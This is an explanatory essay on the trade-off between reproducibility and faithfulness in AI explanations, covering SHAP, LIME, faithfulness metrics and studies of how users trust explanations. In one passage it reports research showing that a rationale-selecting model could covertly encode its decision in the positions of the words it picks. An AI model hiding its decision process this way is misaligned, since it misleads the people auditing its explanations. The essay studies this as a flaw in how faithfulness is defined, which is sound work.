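# Should Explanations of AI Decisions Be Reproducible, Even at Some Cost to Faithfulness?

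## What it means for an explanation to be reproducible and to be faithful

An explanation of an AI decision says why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use explanations to justify outcomes to the people affected, guide human reviewers and show regulators that they comply with the rules. Several of the most common explanation methods rely on random sampling, so the same method can give two different explanations of the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a credit model refuses Alice a loan with high confidence. One run of the explanation software lists the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three main reasons. A second run, on the same model and application, instead lists her savings, her checking account and her credit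 history.

Alice could reasonably ask for a single list and for that list to be accurate. Engineers know several ways to make the lists agree, but some of them make the list a less accurate account of what the model computed. The dispute is over whether a lender should accept that loss of accuracy.

### Three kinds of sameness

Three properties of explanations need separate names, because the field's vocabulary is unsettled. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions in use and finds that one paper may call a property robustness while another calls the same property stability, or even fidelity.

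Reproducibility means that running the same method again on the same model and input gives the same explanation. Alice's lists fail this test. *Stability under retraining* means that the explanation stays the same when engineers retrain the model on the same data with a different random seed, the number that starts a random number generator. *Robustness* means that the explanation changes little when the input changes little. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, makes much the same distinctions and notes that few researchers explicitly consider whether explanations repeat on identical inputs.

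Each property has its own measure. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) scores reproducibility, under the name of stability, by producing ten explanations of one prediction and averaging the correlation between them. For robustness, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, take the largest change in the explanation $\Phi$ that any small change to the input $x$ can cause:

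$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ is a nearby input and $r$ sets how near $y$ has to be. To distinguish reproducibility from stability under retraining, Hwang and colleagues first hold the trained model fixed and change the explanation method's seed, then hold the explanation method fixed and change the training seed.

The distinction matters because a failure means something different in each case. When reproducibility fails, the model and the applicant have not changed, so the variation can only come from the explanation procedure. *Unifying VXAI* points out that two models can reach the same prediction through quite different internal processes, so an accurate explanation may have to change after retraining. Faithfulness may also require less robustness: Subhash and colleagues observe that if a model's output changes quickly around some input,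 a faithful explanation may need to change quickly too.

Whether to give up some faithfulness for consistent explanations is therefore mainly a question about reproducibility. Stability under retraining matters almost as much, because an applicant who reapplies after a routine retraining sees only that the reasons have changed. Much of the relevant research measures robustness, which is a separate issue.

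### How SHAP and LIME arrive at their numbers

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. In a loan model, the features include income and savings. People usually read the largest numbers as the main reasons for the decision. Many attributions are based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players.

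Imagine filling in an empty application one feature at a time, in some order. Each addition changes the model's output, and the method credits the change to the feature just added. How large the change is depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

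$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a set of features already present, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only those features are present. The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ (Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this formula into SHAP, a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values. They also proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the numbers account for the whole output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Once $v$ is fixed, there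 is therefore only one correct set of values. If two SHAP runs differ, either the software estimated those values imprecisely or $v$ changed between the runs.

Both things happen because the formula takes so much computation. With $d$ features, it runs over $2^{d-1}$ subsets of the other features for each one. The German Credit data behind Alice's case have 16 features, which makes 32,768 subsets per feature and 65,536 in all. Thirty features make more than a billion in all. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

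A further cost comes from the absent features. A loan model cannot run on an application with blanks, so SHAP fills them in from background data, a set of reference records that usually come from the training data. The value of a subset is then an average over those records:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z}\bigl[f(x_S,\,Z_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

The features in $S$ take the applicant's values, and the rest take their values from a reference record $Z$. An exact calculation for one applicant with 16 features and 100 reference records takes about 6.5 million runs of the model.

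SHAP software economises by sampling, and it does so in two places. It draws a limited number of background records, often 100, and it draws a limited number of orders or subsets. The simplest version picks orders at random and averages the changes it sees. This estimate is right on average, and its variance falls in proportion to the number of orders. The more common Kernel SHAP picks subsets, runs the model on each and fits a linear function to the results, in which a subset of size $k$ has the weight

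$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weighting the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, provided the fit covers every subset. Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 subsets per explanation, which covers every subset for a model with ten features or fewer, but only one in 64 for the German Credit data. Their reruns redrew the background records, and the subsets drawn by the software may also have varied, because its seed setting did not fully control that draw. For models that consist of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values in reasonable time.

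LIME takes another route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out to describe how a model behaves near one input, on the view that a complicated model may still be roughly linear close up. The procedure has five steps:

1. Represent the input as a row of ones, one for each part that a person can recognise, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image.
2. Switch off a random selection of the parts, and repeat this to get $N$ altered inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues report timings for $N = 5{,}000$.
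3. Run the model on each altered input $z$ and record its output $f(z)$.
4. Weight each altered input by its distance $D$ from the original, using $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, so that near neighbours count for most.
5. Select a small number of parts, fit a linear function $g$ that minimises $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ is the row of ones and zeros for $z$, and read the reasons off the coefficients.

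Step 2 is random, so a new seed gives a different set of altered inputs and a slightly different line. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to sampling noise. But *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME also estimates a different quantity from SHAP. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights do not recover the Shapley values, so the two methods can give different explanations even without sampling error.

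Language models add another form of explanation, the *rationale*, in which the model states reasons in words before or after its answer. A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random according to a set of probabilities, so asking again can produce different reasons. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that justify their predictions, uses the word more narrowly, for snippets of the input that support the output. One of its seven datasets, a set of commonsense questions, comes with both snippets and free-text reasons, but the benchmark keeps only the snippets. The two forms need different tests, because a researcher can delete a snippet and see whether the prediction changes, while a sentence like "the applicant's finances look unstable" points to no definite part of the input.

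### Faithfulness and how researchers measure it

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did to reach its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce a very plausible paragraph about a decision, with no guarantee that the paragraph reflects the model at all. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind, because it gives the judge no reason for doubt.

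On Jacovi and Goldberg's account, human ratings cannot test faithfulness, because someone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will fail to match the model on some input. The sensible question is whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Giving up some faithfulness makes sense only if faithfulness comes in degrees.

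In practice, researchers test faithfulness by changing the input and observing how the output responds. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts three well-known measures in a common notation, where $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of refusal.

*Infidelity*, from Yeh and colleagues, treats the attribution as a forecast. If the numbers $\phi$ are right, then subtracting an amount $I$ from the input should lower the score by $\phi^\top I$, which is each feature's number times the change in that feature, summed. Infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast over some chosen distribution of changes, and lower is better:

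$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The other two measures come from DeYoung and colleagues and apply to a selected set of reasons $R$. *Sufficiency* asks how much of the score is lost when only the selected features remain. A low value is good, because it means the reasons nearly carry the decision by themselves:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

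*Comprehensiveness* asks how much of the score is lost when the selected features go and everything else stays. Here a high value is good, because it means the model depended on those reasons:

$$\mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

DeYoung and colleagues had LIME rank the words of movie reviews by their importance to a classifier. Deleting the top-ranked words lowered the classifier's probability for its own prediction by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.058 when the words were ranked at random. Keeping only the top-ranked words lowered it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for the random ranking. These figures are averages over cut-offs from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. LIME found words that mattered to the model, but a drop of 0.187 leaves most of the model's confidence unexplained.

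### A refusal with three causes

A hypothetical lender's model computes a denial score. The score rises by 4 if income and savings are both low, and by 1.7 if the credit file is short. Low income or low savings alone adds nothing. The applicant has all three problems, and the reference applicant has none. The lender reports only the two main reasons, as a US creditor does in the adverse action notice that the law requires after a refusal.

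Three features can be added in six orders. In the three orders where income comes after savings, income is credited with the whole 4, because adding it completes the pair. In the other three it gets nothing. Its exact Shapley value is the average, 2, and the same reasoning gives 2 for savings. The short file gets 1.7 in every order, so its value is 1.7. The three values add up to the full score of 5.7, and the two reasons to report are low income and low savings.

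If the lender estimates these values from a single random order, whichever of income and savings comes later gets 4 and the other gets 0, so the estimate is either (0, 4, 1.7) or (4, 0, 1.7). Either way, the top two reasons include the short file and leave out income or savings, whose actual value is larger. The list is wrong on every run, and two runs agree only half the time.

Using more orders makes a wrong list less likely. The estimate for income is 4 times the share of orders in which income comes after savings, and the list is wrong when that share is below 42.5% or above 57.5%. With 100 orders, the chance of this is about 13%, the same as the chance of getting at most 42 or at least 58 heads in 100 coin tosses. With 1,000 orders, it is about two in a million.

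| Method of estimation | Runs with a wrong list | Chance that two runs give the same list |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | all | 50% |
| 100 random orders | about 13% | about 76% |
| 1,000 random orders | about 2 in a million | over 99.999% |
| One order, seed fixed | all | 100% |
| All six orders | none | 100% |

Nobody would sample with only three features, since going through all six orders gives the exact answer. But the same arithmetic applies to a neural network with thirty features, which has too many orders to list.

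"Wrong" here means that the list departs from the Shapley values. The faithfulness measures mostly agree with this standard. Suppose that removing a fault means replacing it with the reference applicant's value, and that every combination of removals is equally likely. The exact values then have an infidelity of 2, which is better than the 4 of the one-order estimate (4, 0, 1.7). The correct pair of reasons has a sufficiency of 1.7, also better than the 4 of the pair "low income, short file". But the wrong pair scores better on comprehensiveness, at 5.7 against 4, because removing low income already cancels the joint penalty and removing the short file cancels the rest. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

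Reproducibility and faithfulness are separate properties with one logical link. Two different sets of numbers for the same quantity cannot both be exact, so if a list changes when the method is rerun, at least one version is inexact. Agreement between runs proves much less, and Jacovi and Goldberg make a parallel point about similar inputs. If a method explains similar decisions differently, that is grounds for calling it unfaithful, but proving it faithful this way would require checking a vast number of cases. How much faithfulness the lender gains or loses depends on how it makes the runs agree.

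Drawing more orders improves both properties, as the first three rows of the table show, but takes more computing time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over the neighbourhood of an input and found that, in most cases, moderate averaging lowered both the sensitivity of the explanation and its infidelity. Their result concerns small changes to the input rather than reruns, so it only indirectly supports the idea that making explanations more reproducible also makes them more faithful.

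Fixing the seed makes the output perfectly reproducible but does not make it more faithful. With a fixed seed and one order, the lender sends out the same wrong list every time. With 100 orders, there is a 13% chance that the lender has picked a seed that gives this applicant a wrong list, and rerunning the calculation with that seed will not reveal the mistake. *XAI-Refine* (2026), which describes a system for explaining models that predict age from brain data, states that reproducibility across seeds does not establish that an explanation accurately characterises the model. The system therefore checks faithfulness separately for each analysis. Yeh and colleagues give the extreme case of a constant explanation, which is the least sensitive to its input but is uninformative because it is the same for everyone.

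The choice of reference applicant can also make the two properties conflict. Suppose that half of the lender's past applicants have no faults and the other half have only low income. Against a low-income reference, the applicant's income is not unusual, so savings receive the whole 4 and the exact values are (0, 4, 1.7). These same numbers were an error before. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two features: with a reference of (0, 0) the credit splits evenly, and with a reference of (1, 0) it all goes to the second feature. Averaged over all past applicants, the lender's exact values are (1, 3, 1.7), so the reasons to report are low savings and the short file. If the lender draws one past applicant at random for each run, it reports that list half the time. If it always uses the faultless applicant, it reports low income and low savings on every run, which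 is not the list that the full comparison supports. Hwang and colleagues say that changing the background in this way changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. On that view, the repeated list is an exact answer to a narrower question, and it misleads only if the lender presents it as a comparison with past applicants in general.

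## The case for putting reproducibility first

People who put reproducibility first think a slightly less faithful explanation is often better if it stays the same each time someone asks for it. A refused applicant or a doctor has to act on the explanation, which is hard if it keeps changing. For example, a lender that compares every applicant with the same faultless reference applicant loses some information but gets a list of reasons that never changes.

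Developers of stable versions of LIME have called for stable explanations in medicine and credit. In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) call stability "of utmost importance to earn the trust of medical professionals" in computer-aided diagnosis. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), two of whom work at the credit-information company CRIF, treat unambiguous explanations as a key requirement. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) make a related demand for finance in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*. They argue that an insurer's estimate of its future claims, or a decision on where to allocate capital, has to be "the same answer tomorrow", and that an independent party must be able to reconstruct it from the same inputs. The three work for a firm that develops systems of the kind they recommend. They also want to be able to trace every figure to its source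 records, so they are not offering to give up faithfulness in exchange for reproducibility.

The view has a moderate and a strong form, which differ in how much faithfulness they would give up. In the moderate form, proposed by Visani and colleagues, the user sets a minimum for how closely LIME's linear function must match the model near the input, and the software then makes the explanation as stable as it can without going below that minimum. In their medical example the minimum is an $R^2$ of 0.9, which allows about a tenth of the variation in the model's nearby outputs to go unexplained. The strong form requires identical output on every run and sets no minimum for faithfulness. Zafar and Khan achieve this in DLIME by replacing LIME's random samples with existing training records. They concede that a small dataset may make the result less accurate, and they hope to solve this "while keeping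 the model explanations stable".

### Reasons that a person can use

Disputing a decision or acting on it takes time, and the reasons need to stay the same in the meantime. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis on models that predict student performance, gives the example of a student who is predicted to do badly in an exam. The system recommends studying chapter 5, but the student has no time that day. The next day, it rates the student's work on chapter 5 as excellent and recommends the videos for chapter 3.

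The hypothetical loan applicant with low income, low savings and a short credit file could face the same problem. With one random order per run, the lender's list includes either savings or income but never both. Fixing either one would take 4 points off the score of 5.7, so each list, though wrong, contains a reason worth acting on. An applicant who sees both lists may improve each a little and fix neither, so this applicant is better off if the list stays the same, even though it is wrong.

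This works only because the error does little harm. Both lists also contain the short file. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 3 and the applicant proves that the file is not short, the score falls only to 4 and the lender still refuses. Disputing a reason can change the outcome only if the reason is roughly right as well as constant. That favours the moderate form of the view, which requires a minimum level of faithfulness, over the strong one.

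One argument for reproducibility is equal treatment. If two applicants submit identical records, and one is told that savings were the problem while the other is told that it was income, the difference comes only from the random numbers used to generate the explanations. Fixing the random seed prevents this, provided the software resets it for every applicant. If the lender sets the seed only once each morning, the first and fiftieth applicants will get different random draws even if their records are identical.

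If the seed is reset each time, applicants with identical records get the same reasons, including the same wrong ones. This is not obviously fairer than letting the errors vary at random. A fixed error that always leaves out income misinforms every applicant of that kind, while random errors misinform different applicants in different ways. Identical records are also rare. Two people whose incomes differ by a few dollars are in the same position by any ordinary standard, but a shared seed removes only one source of difference between their lists of reasons. Whether the lists agree then depends on robustness, which rerunning the method does not test.

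### Audit and the freedom to rerun

An auditor who checks a lender's refusal a year later needs to establish that the lender's method produced the reasons the applicant received. The most direct check is to run the method again. If the system takes several steps, the auditor also has to decide which of them must match. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, examined 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents, which are language models that call software tools to complete a task, on synthetic compliance and data-handling work. One data-handling configuration repeated its decision across all trials on 84% of cases but repeated the order of its tool calls on only 26%. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have passed many cases in which the order of the calls had changed. In some compliance cases, the agent made the same sequence of calls but recorded a different decision.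 Khatchadourian also treats whether the evidence supports a decision as a separate question from whether the decision repeats.

The audit argument is strong, but it justifies a weaker requirement than its supporters sometimes suggest. Vandeventer and colleagues call a system reproducible if its input, configuration and version together determine its output. A method that samples at random, such as ordinary LIME, can meet that definition if the lender records the seed as part of the configuration, so the auditor does not need a less faithful substitute.

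A lender that can rerun an explanation can also choose which version to issue. If the hypothetical lender would rather not mention income, it can rerun the explanation until income drops out of the top two reasons. With 100 random orders per run, this happens in about one run in 15. The lender has an even chance of getting at least one such list in ten runs, and a 97% chance in fifty. The applicant sees only the list that was issued and cannot tell how many others the lender generated first.

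When explanations conflict, people can choose between them, and many do so by intuition or personal rules of thumb. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations that different methods gave for the same prediction of a defendant's risk of reoffending. When participants said why they preferred one explanation, about a third of their reasons were that it matched their intuition. Fourteen had met such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to do so, and only two proposed measuring something such as faithfulness. The participants were choosing between methods rather than between reruns, and they had nothing to gain from the choice, unlike a lender with a preferred answer.

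Fixing the seed removes this freedom only if the lender cannot pick the seed after seeing the results. Otherwise it can try fifty seeds for one applicant and keep the most convenient. A single seed for all applicants, set before any of them apply, is a much better safeguard and also helps treat them equally. Sampling more orders works too, and it takes more computing time but does not reduce faithfulness. With 1,000 orders, a run leaves out income about once in a million times, so even a lender that tried a thousand runs would have only about a one in a thousand chance of getting an explanation that omits it.

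### Whether users lose trust

Zafar and Khan say that an explanation that keeps changing creates distrust, particularly in medicine. They tested DLIME on three medical datasets but not with doctors, and the evidence for their claim is thin. No study appears to have measured how doctors, or people whose applications were refused, react to seeing two runs of SHAP or LIME on the same decision, though three experiments come fairly close.

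The thesis on student models reports interviews with 15 experts in the science of learning. Each expert imagined teaching a course of more than 100 students, with advice from either two human teaching assistants or two models. The models had the same design and were both 96.65% accurate. For one student, the two advisers agreed that the student was struggling but gave slightly different reasons. For another, they gave completely different reasons. For a third, they also disagreed about the student's performance.

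The experts trusted fewer of the models as the differences between the reasons grew, and the number fell considerably when the reasons became completely different. Their trust in the human assistants stayed level. All 15 could believe that two assistants might agree about a student for different reasons, but three could not imagine this of two models with the same design. This supports the idea that people hold software to a stricter standard of consistency than they hold each other. But the two models were built separately, so the finding bears more closely on retraining than on reruns. In the case with completely different reasons, the interviewers had also made one adviser's reasons easier to act on.

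The same experts rated the importance of consistency from 1 to 5 in three imagined settings. The average was 4.8 for running a school, 4.53 for teaching a class and 3.66 for tutoring one student. Across the settings, consistency scored only 0.105 points above the other qualities on the list, including faithfulness. These experts wanted consistency, but their ratings do not suggest that they would have given up much else for it.

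In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, most of them graduate students, two versions of GPT-4's output, one with a single answer and one with ten answers to the same question. Questionnaires found no significant effect on trust, although a sample of 19 could easily miss one. For five participants, the question was whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and why. The justifications varied in structure and focus while the main answer stayed the same, and some of the five said in interviews that their trust had not fallen. One said that after getting the same main answer every time, they would not even check it on Google. Participants with a logic puzzle, where the answers themselves conflicted, were more critical. Variation in the reasons alone may therefore damage trust less than the trust argument for reproducibility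 assumes, at least where little is at stake for the reader.

The remark about Google also points to a weakness in the argument. Repetition can win trust whether or not the repeated answer is right, and less trust is sometimes better. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, asked 178 people to pick out fake hotel reviews with the help of a model that was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. Some participants saw the model's prediction and the words that LIME gave as reasons for it. Others also saw a second model's opposing prediction and the reasons for that one. Those who saw the disagreement followed the first model's mistakes significantly less often and reported the lowest trust in the AI's predictions, and their overall accuracy did not fall significantly. The two models differed in their predictions as well as their reasons, so the result does not transfer directly to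 Alice's two lists, but it does show that losing trust is not always bad. A doctor who becomes wary because an explanation keeps changing has learned something true about the software if the changes come from too little sampling.

### Whether a stored copy would be enough

Saving explanations could meet several of these needs with no loss of faithfulness. The lender could save the first explanation it issues and send the same one whenever the applicant asks again, which would give the applicant fixed reasons to dispute. A doctor who reopened a patient's file would also find the explanation unchanged. The method that generates the explanations could still sample at random.

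Saving a copy of each explanation does not ensure equal treatment, since two identical applicants may have different explanations on file. It also does not stop a lender from choosing a convenient explanation, because the lender may have generated 50, saved the one it preferred and deleted the rest. An auditor can use the copy to confirm what the applicant received, but not that the method would have produced it, since an employee could have typed it.

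Supporters of reproducibility base much of their reply on this last gap. Vandeventer and colleagues describe logs, checks and human review around a language model as an "exoskeleton", and see the need for one as a sign that the model is wrong for the job. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) treats replay as a basis for trusting AI agents that use tools. Under its scheme, a provider commits in advance to a level of reproducibility. At the highest level, replaying any input with its seed must reproduce the original output exactly, so an outsider can test the commitment instead of relying on the provider's files.

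The reply is strong if the lender stores only a copy of the list. It is much weaker if the lender also stores the seed, the background records, and the software and model versions, because an auditor can then regenerate the list and compare it with the copy. If the lender also committed to the seed in advance, the auditor can rule out that the lender searched for a seed that gave a convenient list. These steps don't reduce faithfulness, because they don't change what the method computes.

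Exact reproducibility requires software that gives the same output when given the same seed, and a language model that writes out reasons may not meet that condition. For such cases, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* offers a looser commitment, under which a replay only needs to resemble the original. For prose, it sets the pass mark at 0.10 on a character-matching score. It also reports that outputs from different providers' models match at 0.114 on average and describes this as well below the pass mark, although 0.114 is above 0.10. With that pass mark, an output from a different provider's model with the average score would count as a successful replay.

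## The case for putting faithfulness first

An auditor who reruns a lender's explanation method and gets an exact match has confirmed that the method produced the explanation, but not that the model refused the applicant for the reasons given. People who put faithfulness first think the second point matters more, because they see an explanation as a claim about the model, which can be reproducible and still false.

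In *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), Bove, Laugel and colleagues argue that developers should check an explanation's faithfulness before anything else about it. One reason is that developers cannot interpret other problems without this check. For example, they cannot tell whether an explanation that changes sharply between similar inputs is faulty or accurately reflects the model.

The view relies on the distinction between faithful explanations and merely plausible ones. Jacovi and Goldberg took this distinction from earlier work and argued that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility. They also reject usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the first kind more convincing, so they would follow the model mostly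 when it was right, yet every explanation would misstate what the model relied on. Likewise, the refused applicant does better with one constant wrong list than with two changing ones, but that benefit is not evidence that the list is accurate.

### What a stable false reason costs

An applicant who receives a false reason may spend months fixing the wrong thing. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a loan model in which only income matters, although job, industry and education are correlated with it. An attribution method may give all four high scores, and the applicant may then consider a new career when a promotion would have been enough.

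Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often the reasons given for a refusal fail to help the applicant. They trained models on three lending datasets and used SHAP and LIME to list the top four features for each refused applicant. For a simple linear model of home-equity loans, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that the applicant could change, on its own, to win approval. Much of this is not due to unfaithfulness, because 59% of the refused applicants had no such feature. Among the 41% who did, SHAP named at least one for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. Even the lists that missed these features may be faithful, since the features that contributed most to a refusal need not be the ones that would reverse it. Applicants therefore need more than a faithful explanation to know what to change, but if the explanation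 is unfaithful, they can succeed only by luck.

Clinicians and developers need faithful explanations because they use them to find out what the model relied on. Suppose a model detects pneumonia partly from a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, but the explanation always points to the lungs. A clinician would conclude that the diagnosis rests entirely on medical evidence. A developer investigating a wrong diagnosis would collect better lung images and leave the label in place. Running the explanation again would reinforce both mistakes because it would give the same result.

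A false reason can also conceal discrimination. US lenders have to state their reasons partly because Congress expected this to discourage discriminatory lending. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the explanation need not be faithful, a lender can refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and state an innocuous reason instead.

Stability makes this kind of error harder to detect, because averaging reduces random errors but not constant ones. Suppose the hypothetical lender uses one random order per applicant, and an investigator obtains the attributions for 100 applicants with low income, low savings and a short credit file. Averaging them is equivalent to using 100 random orders for one applicant, so the investigator has about an 87% chance of recovering the correct two reasons. If the lender instead resets to the same seed for every applicant, all 100 attributions are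 identical, so averaging doesn't correct the error and the investigator would miss the omitted reason even if it were a stand-in for race.

### Variation as a warning

Variation can also alert an ordinary reader that something is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictional language model. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

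The contradictions were a weak warning, since most participants still accepted the wrong answer. They also occurred within a single explanation, where they were hard to miss. And because they arose naturally in three questions, differences between the questions may account for some of the effect. *One vs. Many* (Lee et al., 2024) comes closer to the case of reruns. Its participants saw several outputs for the same input, some of them wrong. Inconsistent outputs lowered readers' opinion of the AI but improved their comprehension, most of all when they read two passages.

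This argument is more persuasive for auditors and developers than for applicants. A refused applicant usually gets one notice, so only someone who can rerun the method could notice differences between runs and treat them as a warning. A lender could also warn applicants directly that the explanation may vary. Bove and colleagues describe methods that measure how much an explanation varies and present this to the user as uncertainty. They add that users who see unstable explanations may reject the whole system, sometimes because they take the instability as proof of unfairness.

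### Faithful to which claim?

A more serious objection is that faithfulness has no single accepted measure. Jacovi and Goldberg raised part of this problem themselves in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where they called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". They examined systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. Researchers had called the selected words a faithful explanation because the second component receives nothing else. But the first component could determine the answer and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by selecting words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for another.

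To test whether systems could be encoding their decisions in the positions of the words they selected, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier on those positions alone. On a news-sorting task where guessing would succeed 25% of the time, it predicted the systems' decisions 35% to 42% of the time. This does not prove that the systems used such a code, but the accepted definition of faithfulness allowed it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed *aligned faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to describe the steps that led to the decision and to mean what its readers take it to mean.

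Later work refines the standard. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates evidence about a model from the interpretation of that evidence, and argues that only the interpretation can be aligned or misaligned. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities and concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the conditions for faithful explanation into training. Their language model computes through named concepts and an unnamed remainder, whose contributions add up exactly to each output's score. The sum can be exact even if a concept's name is misleading, so they separately measure how well the names fit.

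Even when everyone agrees on what the model computes, two measures of faithfulness can favour different explanations. Suppose a diagnostic model adds 6 to a patient's score if a scan, a blood test or both are abnormal. It adds 3 if the patient is over 60, and it ignores blood pressure. A patient over 60 with high blood pressure and two abnormal tests scores 9. The explanation can give only one reason. Sufficiency is the score lost by keeping only that reason, and comprehensiveness is the score lost by removing only that reason.

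| Reason given | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 3 | 0 |
| Age over 60 | 6 | 3 |
| High blood pressure | 9 | 0 |

The scan is the best reason by sufficiency because it would produce most of the score by itself, but age is the best by comprehensiveness because the blood test would still contribute the full 6 without the scan. The two measures give different answers because the scan and the blood test duplicate each other. If every feature contributed independently, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always add up to the full score and would rank explanations identically.

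The blood test would score the same as the scan on both measures. So a method that named the scan on one run and the blood test on the next would be equally faithful both times, but not reproducible.

Shanklin and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers infidelity, which tests how well the attributions predict changes in the score. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the measures rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses one model with four features and a full score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three sets of attributions, taking the two largest numbers in each as the reasons.

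| Attributions | Reasons | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first set gets a perfect score on infidelity because it matches the four single-feature drops exactly. But features 1 and 2 produce a score of only 1 by themselves, so the set does worst on sufficiency. Each measure ranks a different explanation first, even though the model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur in models that lenders or hospitals use.

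To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write faithfulness measures in a common form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score. The distribution $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, which are the altered inputs to try. The assessment $\ell$ specifies which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. The paper reconstructs eight existing measures this way.

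| Measure | Comparison | Response that counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Change the input at random | The score changes as the attributions predict | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features, all of one size | Larger drops go with larger attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the stated reasons | The score drops | Mean |
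| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturb more and more of the top-ranked features | The score drops | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Disturb the top-ranked features | The score moves in either direction | Mean |
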